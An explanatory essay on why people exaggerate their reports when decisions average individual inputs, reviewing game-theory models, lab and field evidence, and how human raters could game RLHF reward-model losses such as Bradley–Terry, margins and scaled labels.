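Adding 0.6 does no harm in itself. When Petra reports 0.8, anyone who knows her bias can work out that her score was 0.2, and Rosa's report offsets the inflation. Information is lost when Petra reports 1, because her score could then be anything from 0.4 to 1.

In this example, the expected squared gap between the investment and the average true score is 0.0088. If the company ignored its directors and invested 0.5, the gap would be 0.0278. The exaggerated reports therefore remove about two-thirds of the expected squared error.

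Larger groups lose more of each expert's information. Someone with Petra's bias reports 1 for 77% of possible scores in a group of five with balanced biases, and for 92% in a group of seven. In a group of nine or more, she reports 1 whatever she has found. *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2008), an earlier version of the work, shows that if biases vary continuously, the outcome converges to a constant as the group grows, regardless of what the members know.

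The loss of information matters less than it seems to in this model. The average of many independent scores would be close to 0.5 even if everyone were honest, so a large group has little to learn from its members anyway. Having a small weight in the average is also not enough to make people exaggerate. Rausser and colleagues prove that when all the experts have the same bias, honest reporting is an equilibrium in a group of any size, because nobody needs to offset an opponent's report.

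### Wider scales and more directors

Petra and Rosa exaggerate more on a wider scale, but the investment stays the same. If the company widens the scale to run from −1 to 2, Petra adds 1.6 and Rosa subtracts 1.6. Petra still reaches the top whenever her score is above 0.4. Rausser and colleagues prove that, in balanced groups, the width doesn't affect the decision as long as the scale covers every possible score.

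If the company narrows the scale to 0.2–0.8, Petra adds and Rosa subtracts only 0.4, but they hit the limits just as often. Quinn, who was honest, can no longer report a score outside that range. The expected squared error rises slightly, from 0.0088 to 0.0094. Rausser and colleagues see their result as an argument for "free speech", because wider limits increase misreporting but never make the decision worse.

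It matters if only one end of the scale has a limit, as with prices, which can't be negative but have no natural maximum. If the scale started at 0 and had no top, Petra would add about 1.09, Rosa would take off 0.85, and even Quinn would take off 0.6 to counter Petra. On average, Petra would get exactly the investment she wants.

Rausser and colleagues also ask whether a board should add biased experts. Suppose Quinn is the only director, and the company assumes a score of 0.5 for both demand and safety. The expected squared error is 0.0185. Adding Petra and Rosa reduces it to 0.0088, even though each exaggerates to offset the other. They prove that adding such experts always helps if their biases are small enough, below about 0.08 in this example. With a bias above about 0.17, Petra would report 1 whatever her score, so the company would learn nothing from her. Replacing Petra and Rosa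 with two honest experts would eliminate the error. An honest newcomer also gives nobody else a reason to change their report, because there is no exaggeration to offset.

### A reader who discounts

The company could have done better with the same reports by reading Petra's 1 as 0.7, the middle of the range it might stand for. But if Petra expected the company to discount her reports, she would choose them differently. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) analyses the case where the reader discounts reports and the participants know it.

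In his model, a council chooses how much to spend on a public service, from 0 to 1. Each of n residents has an ideal point, and the council knows only that these points are drawn independently, with every value on the scale equally likely. The residents send messages that are free to send and not binding, which economists call *cheap talk*. The council wants to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the residents' ideal points and the amount it spends. It can't commit to a rule in advance, so it reads the messages, estimates each resident's ideal point and spends the average of its estimates.

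A resident who doesn't know what the others will say expects them to contribute an average of ½. From her point of view, the expected spending is

(1/n) × the council's estimate of her ideal point + ((n − 1)/n) × ½.

Her message therefore has a weight of only 1/n, so if the council believed every message, residents would exaggerate just as they do under the average rule. For example, if Sofia, one of five residents, wanted 0.6, she would claim to want 1. Complete honesty is an equilibrium only when there is a single resident, because the council would then do whatever she asked.

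Once the council knows this, it won't take a claim of 1 literally, but discounting the claim gives Sofia even more reason to exaggerate. In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal point falls in a given range sends the same message, and the council treats each of them as wanting the midpoint of that range.

To find the ranges, Kawamura looks at a person whose ideal point is on the boundary between two of them. This person must be indifferent between the two messages, so their ideal point must be halfway between the expected outcomes. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances of three successive boundaries from ½, all on the same side, this condition becomes

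d₁ + d₃ = (4n − 2)d₂.

In the most informative equilibrium, the boundaries between messages approach ½ from both sides. With n residents, each boundary's distance from ½ is the previous distance multiplied by 2n − 1 − 2√(n(n − 1)). For two residents this factor is about 0.17, so the lowest message covers ideal points from 0 to 0.414, the next covers 0.414 to 0.485, and the ranges keep shrinking towards ½. Moderate messages are therefore much more precise than extreme ones, which could come from almost anyone on that side of ½.

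| Residents | Ideal points covered by the lowest message | Residents who send the lowest or highest message | Uncertainty about each resident that the best messages remove | Uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.414 | 83% | 86% | 75% |
| 6 | 0 to 0.477 | 95% | 78% | 75% |
| 100 | 0 to 0.499 | 99.7% | 75.2% | 75% |

The last two columns measure uncertainty by the variance of a resident's ideal point. With 100 residents, infinitely many messages are available, but nearly everyone uses one of two. Similarly, if ten people answer a questionnaire with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", about 97% of them tick one of the "strongly" boxes in equilibrium. The council should read "strongly agree" as an ideal point of about 0.76, not as one close to 1.

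### Why a yes-or-no question works

Suppose the council asks only whether residents want to spend more than 0.5. It estimates that someone who answers yes wants 0.75 and someone who answers no wants 0.25. With five residents, Sofia expects spending of 0.55 if she answers yes and 0.45 if she answers no. She wants 0.6, so she truthfully answers yes. She might like to exaggerate, but a yes-or-no question doesn't let her. For any number of residents, the two expected outcomes are equally far from 0.5, so everyone who wants more than 0.5 prefers to answer yes and everyone who wants less prefers to answer no.

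However, people may answer even a yes-or-no question falsely if its dividing point is far from what they expect the others to want. Suppose the council asks whether each person wants more than 0.3 and believes the answers. A yes from one of the five leads to expected spending of 0.53, and a no leads to 0.43. Someone who wants 0.4 would do better to answer no, even though the truthful answer is yes, because 0.43 is closer to 0.4.

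A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose that 60 of 100 residents want 0.6 and the other 40 want 0. The average ideal point is 0.36, but the council sees 60 yeses and 40 noes and spends 0.55. It can't tell that the residents who said no have much stronger views. Asking for a number would hardly help, because in equilibrium nearly all 100 would still send one of the two extreme messages.

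Kawamura proves that more messages are better if people use them as the equilibrium predicts, so a binary question never gives the council more information than the best alternative. But it loses little information in a large group, and the council doesn't have to work out how much to discount the answers. In *Kohei Kawamura on designing and interpreting customer reviews*, Kawamura recommends binary questions when there are many respondents, and gives the example of YouTube, which replaced its five-star ratings with "like" and "dislike". Raters in AI training also make a binary choice when they choose between two answers.

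If the council already knows how ideal points are distributed, it has little reason to ask a large group anything, since the average will almost certainly be close to 0.5. Kawamura therefore also considers a population whose distribution is unknown. Complete honesty is still not an equilibrium, but honest answers to a yes-or-no question about whether one's ideal point is above 0.5 are. In *Eliciting information from a large population*, Kawamura (2013) finds that a council can't identify the true distribution even from an arbitrarily large sample. It may learn more by asking fewer people, because each has more influence and therefore less reason to exaggerate.

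### Advisers with a bias

Experts who advise a council may be biased as well as have little influence. *Constrained Communication with Multiple Agents* (Kawamura, 2007) shows that these two problems can partly offset each other. Suppose a scientist is one of six advisers and wants spending to be 0.15 higher than her finding justifies. If she were the only adviser, she would want to overstate her finding. In the group, she has no reason to misreport a finding of 0.32, because an honest report leads to expected spending of 0.47, which is what she wants. She would understate a lower finding, because the other advisers pull spending too high even for her. A large bias still outweighs this effect. If she wants spending to be 0.42 higher than her finding justifies, she answers yes whenever the finding is above 0.042, so the council learns almost nothing from a yes.

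A reader who can commit to a rule has another way to discourage exaggeration. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) considers a reader who must accept or reject a proposal when a very large number of people each hold a small, independent piece of information about it. All of them are keener to accept than the reader is, and nobody can check anyone else's report. The best rule is to accept if the reports add up to a moderately high total and to reject if the total is low or extremely high. Overstating is then risky because it could push the total over the upper limit. Honest reports rarely add up to so much, so the reader seldom has to reject a proposal for exceeding the limit. But the proposals rejected this way are among the best, so even this rule falls short of what a fully informed reader could achieve.

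### Wide scales or two options

Rausser and colleagues recommend a scale wide enough for every possible score, while Kawamura recommends offering a large group only two options. The advice conflicts partly because Kawamura's council works out what each message means, and the company that Rausser and colleagues describe can't. Changing the numbers on the scale therefore directly affects the company's decision but makes no difference to the council.

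The participants also differ in what they want and what they know. Kawamura's residents care only about their own ideal points, and they all expect in advance that the others will average 0.5. The directors care about everyone's information and know exactly who is working against them. Rausser and colleagues argue that this is why their model produces counter-exaggeration and related models don't.

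This second difference can reverse the effect of a narrower scale, even when the reader is mechanical in both cases. Suppose 100 residents have evenly spread ideal points and the council averages their reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, nearly everyone reports 0 or 1, and the result is typically about 0.029 away from the average ideal point. The council would do just as well by ignoring the reports and spending 0.5. If it limits reports to between 0.25 and 0.75, nearly everyone reports one of those two numbers, and the typical error falls to about 0.014. Narrowing the scale discounts the reports, as Kawamura's council would have done itself. Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, also finds that the choice of permitted reports matters. When information is evenly distributed and the designer chooses the permitted reports optimally, the average produces better decisions than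 the median in a group of any size.

For the three directors, two options would be worse than a full scale. If they could report only 0.25 or 0.75, Petra would report 0.75 unless her score was below 0.14, and Rosa would report 0.25 unless hers was above 0.86. The expected squared error would rise from 0.0088 to 0.0141. On the full scale, Petra's report rises one-for-one with her score until the report reaches the top of the scale, so it contains information that two options would lose. A resident's report instead jumps from 0 to 1 as their ideal point passes 0.5, which exaggerates the differences between residents. A narrower scale corrects that.

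## Whether people exaggerate in experiments and in practice

A resident who reports 1 may be exaggerating, may sincerely want 1, or may just like using the ends of a scale. These explanations are hard to tell apart in real votes because nobody else knows what the resident wants. In a laboratory, researchers can assign each participant an ideal point and pay them more the closer the outcome is to it. Any difference between the report and the ideal point is then a misreport.

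According to Renault and Trannoy, the first experiment on exaggeration under the average rule was Marchese and Montefiori's *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (2011), in which groups voted on the quantity of a public good. Renault and Trannoy describe the misreporting as moderate, with outcomes between what honest and fully strategic votes would have produced. Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as evidence that people vote strategically. Both descriptions can be true, and later experiments show more clearly when people exaggerate.

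### Twenty-one people on a line

De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, had 168 students in Milan choose numbers from 0 to 20 in groups of 21, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The average of a group's numbers was its outcome. Each student had a position from 0 to 20 and earned 20 points minus the distance between that position and the outcome, at 15 cents a point. In half of the groups, each position belonged to exactly one person, and everyone knew this. In the other half, the computer drew positions at random, so several people could share one. The instructions didn't mention voting.

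In equilibrium, everyone whose position is below 10 chooses 0, everyone above 10 chooses 20, and anyone at 10 chooses 10. The students played 25 rounds. For the first five, they got a new position every round and didn't see the results. For the next 15, they kept each position for five rounds and saw the average after every round. For the last five, they still saw the average but got a new position every round.

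De Sinopoli and colleagues left out people at 0, 10 and 20, whose honest and strategic choices are the same. In the groups with known positions, 44.4% of the remaining choices were at the strategic end of the scale and 8.9% were honest. Including choices within one step raises these figures to 48.9% and 14.2%. The results were almost the same in the groups with random positions, so knowing everyone's exact position made little difference.

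Seeing the results made much more difference. In the first five rounds, only about a quarter of choices were at the strategic end. This table shows how that share changed in the groups with random positions once people saw the averages.

| Rounds with a fixed position | Strategic choices in the first two rounds | Strategic choices in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| First set of five | 29.9% | 50.7% |
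| Second set of five | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| Third set of five | 46.5% | 57.8% |

A preference for the ends of the scale can't explain these increases, because the scale and the participants stayed the same. But people seem to have learned partly by trial and error. In these groups, exaggeration dropped each time people moved to a new position, and it was slightly less common in the final five rounds than in the five before. Someone who had learned that 0 worked well at position 4 might not immediately see that 20 would work well at position 16.

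People near the middle exaggerated least, although they often had the most to gain. In the groups with known positions, those within three steps of an end made the strategic choice 58% of the time, and those within two steps of the middle only 23%. If the other 20 people average 10, someone at 9 who chooses 0 instead of 9 brings the outcome 0.43 closer to their position, while someone at 1 who chooses 0 instead of 1 brings it only 0.05 closer. The person at 9 has more reason to worry about moving the outcome the wrong way, since the others might average 8.5. But some people exaggerated in the wrong direction or chose the middle even when they expected the others to average exactly 10, so confusion probably contributed too.

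The average was usually close to 10 by the end of each set of rounds, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because honest choices would have averaged about 10 as well.

De Sinopoli and colleagues also had 84 students play the same game under the median. Only 19.6% of their choices were honest, and this share did not increase with experience. Many of the other choices were on the same side of the previous outcome as the student's own position (49% of choices in the first set of rounds with feedback). Such a choice usually does no harm under the median, so people have little opportunity to learn that honesty is the safest strategy. The students also chose 0, 10 and 20 more often than other numbers, although extreme choices have no advantage under the median. Some of the extreme choices under the average may therefore have been habit too.

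### Five people who can see each other's votes

Louis and colleagues let people find their best response by trying different numbers. They assigned 135 students at the University of Cyprus to one of three rules: the mean, the *trimmed mean* that drops the highest and lowest votes, or the median. The students voted in groups of five on a number from 1 to 100, and the groups changed every round. Everyone knew all five ideal points. For 20 to 25 seconds, the students could change their votes while the screen showed the others' votes and the outcome and payoffs they would produce. Nearly all sessions lasted 80 rounds.

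The first two rows of the table show how far the outcomes were from two predictions, and the other rows show how far people's votes were from their ideal points.

| Average distance on the scale from 1 to 100 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome from the equilibrium | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Outcome from the result of honest votes | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Vote from ideal point: person in the middle | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
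| Vote from ideal point: the next person on each side | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Vote from ideal point: the two outermost people | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |

Louis and colleagues estimate that outcomes under the mean and the trimmed mean were a weighted average of the equilibrium prediction (about 77%) and the honest-voting prediction (about 23%). For example, if honest votes would average 40 and the equilibrium is 50, a typical outcome would be about 48. The 77% isn't necessarily the share of people who were strategic, because the same outcome could arise if everyone exaggerated most of the way.

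Dropping the highest and lowest votes before averaging (a trimmed mean) hardly reduced misreporting, as the theory of trimmed means predicts. The average misreport was 20.3 under the mean and 19.5 under the trimmed mean, a difference that is not statistically significant. It was 12.5 under the median.

The two outermost people misreported by about as much under the median as under the mean, even though they had almost no chance of gaining from it under the median. A large misreport alone therefore doesn't show that someone is being strategic. People in the middle provide better evidence, because they were almost honest under the median, where a misreport could cost them money, while those under the mean misreported by 17 points on average.

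The researchers deliberately chose ideal points for which the three rules should produce different outcomes, so these distances may not be typical of other groups. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), also concludes that people continue to exaggerate unless the trimming is extreme, and adds that trimming promotes efficiency, as measured by the average payoff.

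### Three projects

In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units among three projects, half of them under the average and half under the scaled median. Each group voted for eight rounds with each of three sets of ideal divisions. People knew only their own ideal division in the first five rounds and everyone's in the last three. After each round, they saw the outcome but not the individual proposals.

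Under the average, only 5.7% of proposals were honest, not counting cases where honesty was also the equilibrium strategy. About 36% matched the equilibrium strategy exactly, and 49% were within 10% of it. When people didn't know the others' ideal divisions, the share of honest proposals fell with experience, from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

In most cases, the equilibrium strategy was to give everything to one's favourite project. But in one set of ideal divisions, two of the five people wanted to give 55 units to the third project and should have given it nothing, because the other three would already give it more than that. Only 11% of all proposals in this set matched the equilibrium, but 28% were the best response to what the others had done in the previous round. Evidently, some people who couldn't work out the equilibrium could still respond to the others' previous proposals.

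Even when many people play the equilibrium strategy, the group may not reach the equilibrium outcome. When the decision was the average of the proposals, fewer than 3% of group outcomes matched the equilibrium exactly, because a single different proposal is enough to change the average.

About 19% of proposals were honest under the scaled median. In a questionnaire, some participants said they had misreported to irritate the others, which would not be expected of people who were either honest or trying to make money.

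### Why the laboratory results differ

The table compares the three experiments for which figures are given above.

| Experiment | Group size | Information | Rounds | Result under the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Sinopoli and colleagues | 21 | Own position, and in half the groups everyone's; the average, from the sixth round on | 25 | 44% of choices strategic, 9% honest (groups with known positions) |
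| Louis and colleagues | 5 | Everyone's ideal point; all votes as they changed | 80 | Outcomes weighted 77% towards the equilibrium (mean and trimmed mean together) |
| Puppe and Rollmann | 5 | Own ideal division, later everyone's; the outcome of each round | 24 | 36% of proposals exactly strategic, 6% honest |

Some of the differences come from what the researchers measured. De Sinopoli and colleagues counted only choices at the end of the scale as strategic, so they would not count someone who preferred 8 but chose 3. That choice would still add to the figure that Louis and colleagues calculated, because it would move the outcome towards the equilibrium.

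The experiments also differed in how easily people could discover what worked. The students in Cyprus had 80 rounds and could see the effect of a vote before committing to it. In Milan, people saw nothing at first and then only the previous average. Puppe and Rollmann's participants had to think about three projects at once.

The size of the gain is a less likely explanation, because people in both experiments often exaggerated for an average gain of less than a cent. Someone in the Milan experiment who chose 0 instead of 5 gained about 3.6 cents if the computer selected that round for payment. It selected one round in five, so the gain averaged about 0.7 cents. In Cyprus, a misreport of 20 points could bring the outcome 4 points closer, which was worth about 0.6 cents on average because only ten of the 80 rounds counted.

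### A vote on real projects

People may behave differently when they vote on something they have an opinion about. For *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) emailed 510 students in Karlsruhe, inviting each group of 17 to divide 100 euros between a bicycle workshop and a garden on campus. Half of the groups used the average and half used the median. The 140 students who took part voted once, without seeing anyone else's vote, and were not paid.

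If people had voted as strategically as they did in the laboratory, their votes should have been more extreme under the average than under the median. The distribution and spread of the votes did not differ significantly between the two. With only 140 voters, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the laboratory results suggest would probably have shown up.

Only five of the 74 people who voted under the average said their vote wasn't their true preference. One of them wanted the workshop to get 85 euros, expected it to get 51 and wrote 100. Under the median, six of 66 said they had misreported, although most of them had little to gain by it. Others may have misreported without admitting it, but the votes were similar under the two rules, which suggests that few did.

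Some votes were extreme under both rules. Of the 138 voters who stated their sex, 28 gave at least 99 euros to one project. Many of them probably strongly preferred one project or saw no point in splitting a small donation. Other votes clustered near 70 and 30 euros, so people may also have favored familiar divisions.

Men were more likely than women to give almost everything to one project (26% compared with 9%). Women also made fewer strategic choices in the Milan experiment, which De Sinopoli and colleagues connect with research suggesting that women lie less. The Karlsruhe votes suggest that men may be more willing to use the ends of a scale even when they aren't lying.

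On average, about five people voted in each group, so someone who preferred a 70–30 split could have moved another six euros to the workshop by voting to give it everything. Most people didn't do this, although people in the laboratory exaggerated to gain less than a cent. But the laboratory participants were earning money for themselves and had been given their ideal points. The students in Karlsruhe were stating an opinion, and misstating it may have felt more like lying. They also voted only once, so the first five rounds in Milan, before people saw any results, are a closer comparison. Exaggeration was much less common in those rounds than in later ones.

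### The French training tax

French firms also decide where real money goes, and each firm's share is often tiny. In 2011, the training tax was 0.5% of a firm's payroll and raised about 2 billion euros. A firm with a payroll of 1 million euros therefore paid 5,000 euros, which gave it a weight of 1 in 400,000. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, usually gave all their money to one institution, although they could split it among any number. They see this as consistent with their prediction that people vote 0 or 1.

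But a firm could have given everything to one school without any strategy. Supporting one school is less work than dividing 5,000 euros among ten, especially for a small firm. A firm may also recruit from one school and not care how the rest of the country's training money is spent, in which case giving that school everything honestly reflects what the firm wants. Schools may encourage such ties too, since some depend heavily on the tax. It provided 22% of the budget of ESSEC, a leading business school, and 10 to 15% at other French business schools.

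A strategic firm wouldn't necessarily support only one recipient either. With three or more possible recipients, it could support several underfunded schools.

A better test would be how firms react to news about other firms' donations. If a school received a large gift, a strategic firm that thought the school now had too much would give to another, while a firm that just wanted a good relationship with the school would keep supporting it. Firms usually choose one recipient, which fits both explanations.

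### Football coaches

American college football coaches have a clear interest in how others see their teams. During the season, about 60 coaches on a panel each ranked the 25 best teams, often including their own. According to the Yale Daily News, the combined ranking was one of three used for the Bowl Championship Series standings. Teams that ranked high in these standings could reach lucrative end-of-season games.

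Kotchen and Potoski (2014), in *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations*, compared individual college football coaches' ballots from 2005 to 2010 with computer rankings, which were free of conflicts of interest. On average, coaches ranked their own team more than two places too high and other teams in their conference almost one place too high, as the Santa Barbara Independent reported in *Study Shows NCAA Football Coaches are Biased in Weekly Rankings* (2011). Coaches also tended to favour teams they had beaten, which made their own wins look more impressive.

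Differences in how people use a rating scale can't explain this, because a coach has to use every rank from 1 to 25 exactly once. Sincere bias is harder to rule out. Coaches see their own players every day and may sincerely believe their team is better than its computer ranking. They also know the teams in their own conference well, and may remember a team they beat as a tough opponent.

The effect of money on the rankings is stronger evidence that the bias is deliberate. Teams in the same conference usually share the income from the final games, so a coach can benefit when a rival from the conference qualifies. Kotchen and Potoski found that coaches ranked teams from their own conference higher when more money was at stake, by about one place for every 3.3 to 5 million dollars. Sincere admiration for familiar teams wouldn't explain why the bias increases with the payment, although coaches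 might convince themselves of whatever is profitable.

Even so, the coaches exaggerated much less than they could have. Moving a team up two places on one of 60 ballots improves its average rank by only a thirtieth of a place. A coach who cared only about the result would put their own team first and leave its closest rivals off the ballot. But the ballots were public, and a coach who ranked a mediocre team first would have looked dishonest. People in die-rolling experiments worry about being suspected of lying, and the same concern could have restrained the coaches.

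### Graded ballots in France

A ballot with grades, unlike a ranking, lets voters decide how much of the scale to use. During the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, Antoinette Baujard and colleagues invited voters to grade the candidates on an experimental ballot in addition to casting their official vote. They tested several scales, including 0 to 2, −1 to 1 and 0 to 20.

A 2018 article on how voters used different grading scales reported that the results were not simply rescaled versions of each other. Negative grades seemed to have a symbolic meaning and affected some candidates more than others. Nuñez and Laslier's theorem implies that strategic voters in a large election would treat the scales from 0 to 2 and from −1 to 1 as equivalent, so the differences are evidence that people respond to the labels on a scale as well as to their incentives.

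These trials can't show how many people would use the middle grades in a real election, because the experimental ballots had no effect on who won. Voters could give a candidate 12 out of 20 without losing any influence over the result. They also had nothing to gain by exaggerating, so a ballot that gave one candidate 20 and all the others 0 was probably sincere or a habit. To measure strategic exaggeration, researchers would need to compare the experimental ballots with graded votes that count.

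### Very small weights

The smallest weight anyone had in these laboratory experiments was 1/21, so they don't show what people do when their weight is one in a million. None of the researchers varied group size alone. Comparing groups of 5 in one experiment with groups of 21 in another doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because the information, the tasks and the number of rounds also differed.

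The laboratory results don't show whether the effort or discomfort of exaggerating would outweigh the gain in a very large group. The participants in Milan often exaggerated to gain less than a cent, but if each choice had counted for only a millionth of the average, choosing 0 instead of 5 would have gained them less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

However, people may misjudge their influence. In the Karlsruhe vote, Puppe and Rollmann asked people to describe the impact of their vote in words, from none to decisive, and matched these answers to ranges in euros. By this measure, 81% of those who voted under the average rule overestimated their impact. They also believed, on average, that almost nine people in their group were voting, when the true average was about five, which should have led them to underestimate their influence. If people in a very large group also don't notice how little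 weight their vote has, they might exaggerate more than the true gain justifies.

Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* that online systems for mass deliberation could push discussion towards extremes. These systems show participants a summary of their views, which may reward people for submitting extreme proposals. The researchers present this as a hypothesis and use examples to show how it could happen.

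Researchers could test small weights in a laboratory without recruiting a million people. They could put one person in a group with computer players whose reports follow a known pattern, and change the number of computer players from 4 to 999,999. The person would have the same ideal point and information each time, and would know how much their report counted. Researchers could also change the payment per point, to separate the effect of a small weight from that of a small reward.

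## Where reward-model fitting takes an average

AI developers sometimes collect feedback from far more people than took part in any of these experiments. Whether a rater can gain by exaggerating depends on what the developers let her report and how they turn the reports into scores. If raters give numerical ratings, the usual method averages them, exactly as in the averaging game. If raters choose between two answers, the usual method counts each choice as one vote, however strongly the rater feels. But developers often add information about how strong the preference is, and some raters submit far more votes than others.

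### Scores fitted by squared error

Suppose n raters score the same answer, and the developers want the single number r that fits their scores best. They usually measure the misfit by the squared error,

(r − s₁)² + (r − s₂)² + … + (r − sₙ)².

This is smallest where its slope is zero, so

2(r − s₁) + 2(r − s₂) + … + 2(r − sₙ) = 0,

which gives r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n. The best fit is the mean, and each rater has a weight of 1/n. (Minimising the absolute gaps instead would give the median.)

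In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one of their reward models by squared error to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. As in any averaging game, a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3 but expects four others to average 2 brings the average closest to 3 by reporting 4.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell show in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters disagree and the reward model has unlimited data, squared-error fitting also converges to the average of what the answer is worth to different people. They see this as a point in its favour because an average reflects how much people care, but it does so only if the raters are honest.

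Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, want developers to collect this kind of information. They asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another and gathered more than 25,000 such judgments. They then fitted the gap between the two answers' scores to the stated amounts by squared error, which makes the fitted gap the mean amount. Nobody had to pay, so a rater could name a large sum at no cost. Whitfill and Slocum describe the amounts as coming out of a fixed budget, which would stop a rater from inflating everything at once. She could still move money from prompts where everyone agrees with her to prompts where she expects opposition. They mention that developers could ideally collect the money, which would make exaggerating cost the rater something.

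### Choices between two answers

Most reward models learn from choices instead. The standard method is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of a rater choosing the first answer depends only on d, the first answer's score minus the second's:

σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

If the scores are equal, the chance is one half. If the first answer's score is 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%.

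Suppose a share p of the raters choose the first answer. The developers pick the gap d that makes these choices most likely, which means minimising the *loss*

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p. It is zero when σ(d) = p, and solving for d gives

d = log(p/(1 − p)).

If 60 of 100 raters choose the first answer, the fitted gap is log(60/40), or 0.41. One more vote raises it to 0.45. A vote changes the gap more when the group is nearly unanimous. Going from 98 votes to 99 raises it from 3.9 to 4.6. At 100 votes the formula gives infinity, so developers need to limit the scores, such as by penalizing large ones.

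A rater can't give her vote more weight by feeling strongly or pretending to. Like the residents who answered Kawamura's yes-or-no question, she has only two reports to choose from. She may still misreport which option she prefers, to shrink a lead that she expects to be too large.

Raters can also gain by voting falsely when there are more than two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. Suppose 100 raters each vote once on every pair of answers from A, B and C. Of these raters, 51 rank the answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, A, C. Honest labels give A 151 wins and B 149. If three of B's supporters falsely say that C is better than A, A drops to 148 wins and B ranks first.

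The limit on each vote hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of 20 students and −1 point to each of the other 80, who find it annoying. The mean is +1.2, so squared-error fitting on honest scores gives the higher score to mentioning the grant. If the students instead choose between the two versions, mentioning it loses by 80 votes to 20, and the fitted gap is −1.4. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar complaint about comparing different prompts. Nearly all raters would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, or one without dangerous medical advice, so the votes look the same even though the second improvement matters far more.

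### How developers put strength back in

One remedy is to ask how much better the chosen answer is. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, raters chose an answer and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The developers turned this label into a *margin* m and used the loss

−log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. They tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both raised the reward model's average accuracy by about half a percentage point.

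Meta later dropped the margin. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it helped less as the amount of data grew. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common practice as keeping only which answer the rater chose, even when the rater also recorded how strongly they preferred it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses margins, which are evenly spaced by default, so a label of 3 sets three times the margin of a label of 1.

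Wang and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, introduced a different loss,

−m log σ(Δ),

in which m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They point out that this is like showing the reward model the strong pairs more than once. It scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score. Plain Bradley–Terry and the version with margins both scored 91.5%. Developers therefore have a reason to use the strength labels, at least when raters fill them in honestly.

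The two losses reward exaggeration differently. The slope of each loss measures how strongly one label pulls the gap Δ towards the rater's choice. This pull is σ(−Δ) for a plain label, σ(m − Δ) for a label with a margin, and m × σ(−Δ) for a scaled label.

| Current lead of the rater's choice (Δ) | Plain label | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 1 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
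| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Under the scaled loss, marking a mild preference as strong always triples the pull. With margins, the pull can never exceed 1, so a rater whose favourite is far behind gains almost nothing by exaggerating. Exaggerating helps more when her favourite is already ahead, because a large margin still pulls when a plain label would have nearly stopped pulling. This fits the Llama 2 developers' finding that margins pushed their reward model's scores towards two extremes, and that larger margins did so more.

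### Ten exaggerators among a hundred raters

Suppose 100 raters compare a formal answer with a chatty one. Of these, 45 mildly prefer the formal answer and 55 mildly prefer the chatty one. Ten of the 45 mark every mild preference as strong.

| Method | Formal answer's lead if everyone is honest | Its lead if ten exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Margins of 1 (mild) and 3 (strong) | −0.37 | −0.28 |
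| Loss scaled by 1 and 3 | −0.20 | +0.17 |
| Loss scaled by 1 and 10 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Squared error on strengths of 1 and 3 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Under the scaled loss, the fitted gap is log(P/Q), where P and Q are the total weights of the labels on each side. The ten exaggerators count as 30 people, so the formal answer wins by 65 to 55. Six would have been enough. With squared error, the developers fit the gap to the average strength, counting votes for the chatty answer as negative. The ten exaggerators move that average from −0.10 to +0.10.

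With margins, the best fit is where the pulls from the two sides balance:

35σ(1 − d) + 10σ(3 − d) = 55σ(1 + d).

The solution is a gap of −0.28, so the chatty answer stays ahead. Even an unlimited margin from the ten would only raise the gap to −0.26. A developer worried about exaggeration would therefore prefer margins to scaling in a case like this, although scaling did better on RewardBench.

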